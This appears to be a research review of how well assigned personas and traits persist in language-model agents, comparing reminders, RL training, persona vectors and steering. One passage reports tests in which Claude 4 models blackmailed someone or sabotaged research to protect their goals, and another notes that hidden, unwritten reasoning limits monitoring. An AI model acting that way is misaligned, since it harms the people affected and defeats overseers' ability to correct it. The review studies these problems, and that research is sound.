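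The improvement probably came from the relevant file paths and error messages in the session. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.32 when the recent work and the next call were the same kind of task, and 0.02 when they were not. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to the retained task information rather than the change in persona.

Even the improvement is uncertain, because the analysis left out cases where either version failed to produce a usable call. When the researchers counted those cases as zero, the improvement was statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6. The test therefore does not show whether a shift in tone affects an agent's choices, which matter most for a trait such as caution.

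### Does coding preserve the default or change it?

Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to their default assistant behaviour, while Ding and colleagues found that it moved them away. Session length, which Ding and colleagues offer as an explanation, cannot be the main reason, because their gaps usually appeared within 25 messages, about the length of a 15-turn conversation.

A more likely reason is that the two groups measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions. A model could be in a typical assistant state when it fixes a bug and still answer a question about its favourite language less cautiously than it would in a new chat.

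An experiment with Qwen 3 32B supports this. Ding and colleagues steered the model back towards the assistant along the axis that Lu and colleagues had found. Its activations moved as intended, but its answers became slightly less guarded. They steered only one layer and tried only four strengths, including zero, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap activations in several layers at once to get a useful effect. The result still suggests that measuring a model's position on the axis is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

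### End points other than the assistant

The state a conversation settles into can also depend on which models take part. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

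Copies of the same model tended to develop a shared style that differed from other models' styles. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did. Nemotron's copies often agreed with each other despite having opposite roles, while Grok's copies rarely agreed. The debates differed by model in much the same way when neither side had a role, so the instruction to argue did not cause these differences.

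Ko and Geiping call these end points attractor-like, but one of the scores they use as evidence is much weaker than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points:

score = (spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres) / spread of A

The paper treats any score above 1 as a sign of separation. As written, however, the formula gives a score above 1 whenever model B's end points vary at all, and two completely overlapping models with the same spread would score 2. Seven of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 2.39. The repeated runs that ended in similar places and the differences in style are better evidence of separation.

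When different models debated, they influenced each other. Partners of Claude Haiku, for example, began to comment more on the conversation. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved from its usual end point (0) towards its partner's (1), and the averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. These averages are hard to interpret because chance alone would give about 0.5. Three unrelated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are all roughly the same distance apart, so the third falls about halfway along the line between the other two. The models' final messages did end up 24% closer together on average than in the debates between copies, though two messages from the same conversation would naturally share some content.

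In their own answers to a questionnaire, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models usually became more neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models told to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive, but it was also supportive when it had no role, so its answers would look the same whether it was keeping an assigned position or expressing its default.

These models had no tools and no task to complete, so agents that code or trade may not reach similar end points. But the results do show that a model without a persona need not behave like an assistant. Ko and Geiping cite a case from Anthropic in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. A team of agents that talk mainly to each other could lose their personas and behave in ways that neither the developer nor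 an ordinary user would recognise as the default.

### A fading persona and a moving default

During an episode, an assigned persona can fade towards the default, as in *Persistent Personas?* and the case of the information broker. Separately, the default itself can change, as it did in therapy-like conversations and perhaps in coding sessions. Ding and colleagues never assigned a trait, so their results are evidence only of a change in the default.

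A test for a return to default behaviour has to run agents without a persona through the whole task too, because their behaviour can also change. Suppose an agent with a careless persona tests 30% of its edits early on and 60% later, while an agent without a persona goes from 50% to 60%. The careless agent seems to have overshot if it is compared with the early default of 50%, but it has returned exactly to the default at the same step.

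THEATRON included such agents, and those with its herding trait clearly had not returned to default assistant behaviour, though this was tested only in a context that did not grow.

How much an agent changes when it returns to its default also depends on how far the trait was from that default. If the assistant is normally methodical rather than flippant, an agent prompted to be careful could lose its persona completely and hardly change, while one prompted to be careless would change a great deal. The observers in *Stable Personas* saw a similar imbalance between the personas with many and few ADHD symptoms, although scores near the bottom of the scale may also have had less room to move. A developer who tests only a careful agent could easily conclude that its prompt is still working when the model would have been just as careful without it.

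## Whether reminders, training or steering make a trait last

A developer whose agent loses a trait can repeat the instruction, train the trait into the model or steer the model's activations. These methods hold the trait in different places, so they should behave differently over a long episode:

| Method | Where the trait is held | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text at the start of the context | Its influence falls as the context grows |
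| Reminder | Text repeated later | Its influence rises after each reminder, then falls again |
| Training | The model's weights | Distance should not matter, but the trait may be missing in unfamiliar situations |
| Steering | Activations, changed at every word | The push stays constant while the program applies it |

A trait's effect on behavior can shrink even when its influence on the log-odds stays constant. Suppose the log-odds that a coding agent tests an edit are *a* + 1 with a careful trait and *a* − 1 with a careless one, where *a* is the task's contribution. When *a* is 0, the agents test 73% and 27% of their edits, a gap of 46 points. If the code becomes fragile and *a* rises to 3, they test 98% and 88%, a gap of 10 points. The gap narrows because the task now leads both agents to test most edits. No method of maintaining a trait can prevent this kind of decline.

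If traits faded through simple dilution, with the model spreading its attention evenly across the context, a reminder would help little. A second copy of a 500-token persona in a 100,000-token context would raise the persona's share of attention only from 0.5% to 1%. A single late reminder can therefore work well only if the model gives extra weight to recent text or the reminder adds something the original lacked.

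### Reminders that vanish after one reply

Leins and colleagues ran the most detailed test of reminders, using simulated students with ADHD symptoms. They compared five kinds of reminder with none, using 200 conversations of 28 turns for each. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others came only when the observers' rating had moved about 4.3 points or more from its level at turn 4.

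The reminders also differed in content. The first was two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona and reflect it naturally. The second repeated the whole persona. For the third, a separate model read the last four turns, compared each symptom's current rating with its rating at turn 4, and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences about any symptoms that had slipped. The program showed each reminder to the model playing the persona for its next reply only, then deleted it.

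| Reminder | Timing | Rating at turn 4 | Rating at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

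All five slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Sending reminders only after the ratings dropped had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. It also used more reminders, because the ratings fell so fast that a typical conversation triggered four or five of the standard reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder. With a milder version of the persona, the two-sentence reminder made no significant difference.

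The ratings on the fixed schedule moved in a sawtooth. When the program repeated the whole persona, the next rating was on average 0.8 points higher than the one before. When it didn't, the next rating was 5.2 points lower. (The second figure includes the steep fall before the first reminder, so it exaggerates the contrast.)

Distance from the persona can't be the whole cause of the decline, though. The last scheduled reminder came after turn 24, and the final rating covers turns 25 to 28. The model wrote one of the two replies in those turns just after its full persona was repeated, yet the rating was still only half its starting level. The student may have already told its most striking stories, or the model may have been imitating its own milder replies, and a reminder fixes neither problem.

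Leins and colleagues also tried five fixed reminders instead of three, in separate runs. With the whole persona, the total fall was 12.7 points with five reminders and 13.1 with three. Both schedules include a reminder just before the final rating, so these totals would be similar even if frequency mattered a lot earlier in the task. The schedules differed most at turn 24, where only the agents on the five-reminder schedule had just received a reminder.

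Reminders may work for longer if they stay in the context. The reminder in *ContextEcho* kept its effect for around a hundred messages, though it came close to giving the answers to the test questions. In FinPersona-Bench, however, even daily reminders moved the aggressive traders further from their target.

### Why the tailored instruction did better

The 87% figure for tailored instructions excludes the decline before turn 8. Over the whole conversation, the average rating fell by 7.7 points with tailored instructions and 19.9 points without reminders, which is a drop about 61% smaller. This is still a much larger reduction than the other reminders achieved.

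Part of the advantage may arise because the model that wrote the instructions was given the same 18 questionnaire items that the observers used for their ratings. If the rating for restlessness had fallen, for example, it could tell the student to fidget. That model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also played the friend and was one of the four observers and one of the four models playing the student. There were no human observers, so it is unclear whether the students seemed more like the original persona or just mentioned more of the questionnaire items.

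Another possible reason is that the instruction partly explained what distractibility meant in a conversation about homework, so the student no longer had to work it out. This fits the evidence from the mystery games, where personas that pointed to particular actions lasted through a change of story better than abstract ones.

For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a program that notices five untested edits and tells the agent to test the next one. This could work very well, but the program would then be supplying much of the carefulness, and it would be hard to tell from the agent's behaviour whether its original trait had lasted.

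A cheaper change leaves the persona alone and relabels the history. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied pairs of models that talk to each other, where one can start to echo the other. Their program stores who said what, then labels each message as the agent's own or its partner's before the agent reads it. They measured drift by asking the same questions about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation:

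drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*E*(answer before), *E*(answer at *t*))

Here *E* turns an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drift is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Relabelling reduced drift in all three models tested, in conversations of up to 20 messages. Human raters found no remaining echoing.

Some apparent loss of persona may therefore be confusion about who is speaking, which would matter more for teams of agents than for one agent reading tool output. However, the measure would wrongly count a client as having drifted if they felt less anxious after good advice.

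### Style settings in coding agents

Commercial coding agents have settings that resemble personas. In early 2026, Anthropic's documentation described "output styles" for Claude Code. Each style added instructions to the end of the system prompt, and Claude Code reminded the model of the chosen style during the session. OpenAI's Codex offered a friendly or a pragmatic personality, which its documentation presented as a communication style.

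Codex resends its whole prompt to the model at every step, but the personality instruction stays near the beginning while tool results accumulate after it. Resending the prompt therefore doesn't count as a reminder in the sense used here.

In Claude Code, changing the agent's wording could also change its decisions. A custom output style removed some of the standard coding instructions, such as the one to verify code with tests, unless the developer chose to keep them. A developer who only wanted a more cheerful agent could have ended up with one that tested its code less. An evaluation of such a setting should compare the agents' actions as well as their tone, and check whether any difference comes from the style itself or from the missing instructions.

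### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Training can do more than a reminder because it changes how the model responds to its prompt. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play therapy patients, students with a preferred way of learning, and partners in open conversation. Therapy patients had been a particular problem because models playing them tended to act as if they were cured after a few kind words.

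In reinforcement learning, a model produces behaviour, receives a score and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each reply fitted the persona. The score for a conversation is the share of replies that did:

consistency = (1/*T*) · Σ *J*(*P*, *r*(*t*)), for *t* = 1 to *T*

*P* is the persona prompt, *r*(*t*) is the reply at turn *t*, and *J* is 1 if the judge finds them consistent and 0 if not. During training, the model received a reward for each reply and could see the whole conversation up to that point. Abdulhai and colleagues also tried scoring whether replies contradicted each other, but such scores can miss drift from the persona, because a simulated patient who is abruptly cured can stay cured without any further contradiction. They saw something like this in models without this training, whose replies drifted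 from the persona but agreed more with one another in longer conversations.

They compared this training with the prompt alone and with two simpler kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce existing replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses existing replies that carry a label of good or bad. These are the consistency scores for conversations of 10 and 60 turns:

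| Role | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy patient | 0.74 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.17 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| Student | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Open conversation | 0.49 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.98 | not given → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.99 |

Reinforcement learning kept scores high at both conversation lengths in all three roles. The therapy patient is the best test of persistence because it is the only role where the untrained model scored much worse in longer conversations. In open conversation, the untrained model scored better in longer conversations, so training there mostly fixed a persona that was weak from the start.

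Each score averages a whole conversation, which hides some of the late decline. If conversations of different lengths unfold in the same way, the scores for 40 and 60 turns (0.638 and 0.571) put the untrained patient's consistency at about 44% of replies in the last third of the longest conversations. The same calculation gives about 86% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Each of the trained model's scores comes from only about ten conversations, so these are rough estimates.

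Training a trait into a model's weights does not guarantee that it lasts. KTO changed the weights, yet its patient lost its persona much faster than the untrained model's did. One difference between the methods is that reinforcement learning had the model generate new conversations and scored them, so the model practised staying in character after its own earlier replies, while the other two methods used existing conversations. If agents drift partly by imitating themselves, this practice could matter a great deal, though Abdulhai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

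The training taught the model to keep following the persona in its prompt, rather than building one particular patient into its weights. This lets a developer change personas without retraining, but it is unclear what would happen if compaction removed the prompt. The program that generated the original conversations also reminded the model of its role at every turn. The untrained scores apparently come from those conversations, so the patient persona declined despite the reminders.

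The judge that gave the rewards also scored the final test, so the model could have learned to score well with that particular judge. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of ten conversations supported the finding of improvement. The judge's earlier ratings of whether a patient's replies fitted the persona had matched people's ratings 88% of the time.

A bigger worry is that the reward may penalise justified change, a risk that Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. One of their example personas is Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from a therapist, Henry admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge marked this as inconsistent, but a guarded person might well behave this way in a good therapy session. A cautious agent trained with this reward might likewise refuse to move faster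 even when the evidence shows that it is safe.

### Character that carries over to new situations

Companies also train general character into their models, with no persona in the prompt. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why some of this training failed to carry over from chat to agents. Claude 4 models had learned good behaviour mostly from conversations without tools. In fictional tests of the models as agents, they sometimes blackmailed someone or sabotaged research to protect their goals.

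Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI behaved well, lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement even though the conversations looked nothing like the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

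Documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, also helped when combined with stories about AIs behaving well. Together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. This fits the earlier evidence on prompts in one respect. An explanation of the reasons behind an example gives the model more information about what else it should apply to than the example alone.

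Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model had partly detached from the character it was trained to have. If so, giving an agent a new persona might weaken its trained traits even at the first step, before the context grows. However, they tested only names, not full personas.

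They also report that the improvements "persisted" through further training, not through a long task. They used reinforcement learning to further train models with and without the character training, and the models with it kept their advantage. The further training used tasks meant to make the models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the character training. Long training on coding alone would be a harder test.

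Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic, reporting that character training at Anthropic often changes Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that generalised best after several others had failed. Both are about whether a trait appears in a new kind of situation. A long episode can contain new situations, such as an emergency after hours of routine work, so poor generalisation could look like decay. Neither account includes a test of the same choice early and late in an episode.

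### Persona vectors

Of the three methods, steering should weaken least as the context grows. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the process of finding a direction in a model's activations for a given trait. Given the trait's name and a short description, a language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one asking for flattery and one asking for candour, along with questions likely to bring out the difference.

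The model under study then answers the questions with both kinds of prompt. The researchers keep the answers that clearly show the trait or clearly lack it, and compute the persona vector as the difference between the two groups' average activations. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Before the model answers, a researcher can measure how far its activations lie along the vector, which helps predict how strongly the answer will show the trait. The vector can also steer the model while it writes, although strong steering lowers general ability. Chen and colleagues also added the vector during training on data that would normally teach a bad trait. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training shifted the weights less toward it, and the trained model showed less of the trait once the vector was removed.

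These experiments measured answers to questions, not tool calls over a long task. In a long task, the monitoring method could help explain why a trait no longer affects behavior. If careful and careless agents acted alike at step 100 but their activations still differed along the vector, the model would still represent the trait, but something else would be outweighing it. If the activations had converged too, the trait would probably have faded.

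Such a test would still need to count actions, because in *ContextEcho*, steering moved Qwen's activations back towards the assistant without making its answers more like the assistant's. But an agent's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so a trait could influence a plan without appearing in the text.

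Steering would cause more problems as a varied task goes on, because the vector acts on every word, including those in decisions where the trait doesn't belong. An agent steered to be bold when it explores a codebase would be steered just as strongly when it decides whether to delete a database. A developer could switch the vector off for some actions, but would have to know in advance which ones. Activation capping avoids some unnecessary steering by acting only past a threshold, but it was designed to keep a model near its default.

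### Game characters with a persona at every step

The longest run with a persona applied inside the model comes from game characters, not language model agents. Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, used a language model once per character, to turn a written personality into a list of numbers. A much smaller network then chose each of the character's actions, such as working, resting or socialising. At every decision, the persona changed the network's activations at each hidden layer:

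*h*′ = γ(*p*) · *h* + β(*p*)

Here *p* is the persona, *h* is the activations, and γ and β are functions, learned in training, that scale and shift *h*. Ordinary steering is the simpler case in which γ is always 1 and β is a fixed vector.

Eight characters, each with one of four personas, lived in a simulated town for 30 minutes and made between 119 and 291 decisions each. The network had trained on episodes of 128 decisions. One persona rested in every minute. The most common activities of the other three made up 57%, 50% and 47% of their behaviour and recurred throughout the session.

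This test was very small, with two characters per persona and one run. Hong chose the four personas because they had behaved very differently in an earlier session. The persona that always rests may be just a stereotype, like the overconfident trader in THEATRON that always bought.

The design also rules out most of the causes of decay. The network has no memory, so the same situation produces the same probabilities at decision 291 as at decision 1. The persona is never far back in a context, and there is no record of past actions to imitate. Persistence under these conditions gives little reason to expect the same from an agent that reads its whole history.

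Hong rewarded the network for meeting the characters' needs and, separately, for behaving in ways that revealed which persona it had. Without the second reward, the network earned more points in the game (118.4 instead of 104.1), but a classifier's accuracy at identifying unfamiliar personas from their behaviour fell from 17.0% to 1.7%, which is chance. Training an agent only to complete tasks might similarly teach it to disregard its persona, and the loss would not show in its task scores.

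The game world could also keep characters from acting on a persona that was still working. In a session with 64 characters, the network's strongest preferences were for leisure and study, at 34% and 29%, but leisure made up almost none of the completed activities and study only 4%. Places filled up and the game sent characters to whatever was free, a limit that stronger steering would not have removed.

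### Which methods have met in the same test

Most of these results can't be ranked against each other, because the studies used different traits, models and measures. A few experiments do compare methods directly:

| Experiment | Methods compared | Length | Agents with tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leins and colleagues | Prompt and five kinds of reminder | 28 turns | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Prompt and three kinds of training | Up to 60 turns | No |
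| Li and colleagues' split-softmax test | Prompt, repeated prompt and extra attention to the prompt | 8 rounds | No |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Prompt, training and steering | Short exchanges | No |

The comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues is the only one in the table that includes steering vectors, and it favoured prompting. It measured how well each method induces a trait, not how long the trait lasts. A prompt could be the strongest method at step 1 and the weakest at step 200. A similar reversal happened in the split-softmax test, where repeating the prompt overtook the change to attention in the later rounds.

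THEATRON fine-tuned a model that traded for months, but its training data taught the loss-averse agent to hold nearly every day, so its results don't show how long a well-trained trait lasts.

A fair comparison would give agents opposite versions of one trait through prompts, reminders, training or steering, then follow their tool calls for hundreds of steps. Researchers would have to adjust the strength of each method so that all had about the same effect on the trait at the first step. Otherwise, a strongly steered agent might seem more persistent than a prompted one only because its trait started out too strong for the task to obscure.
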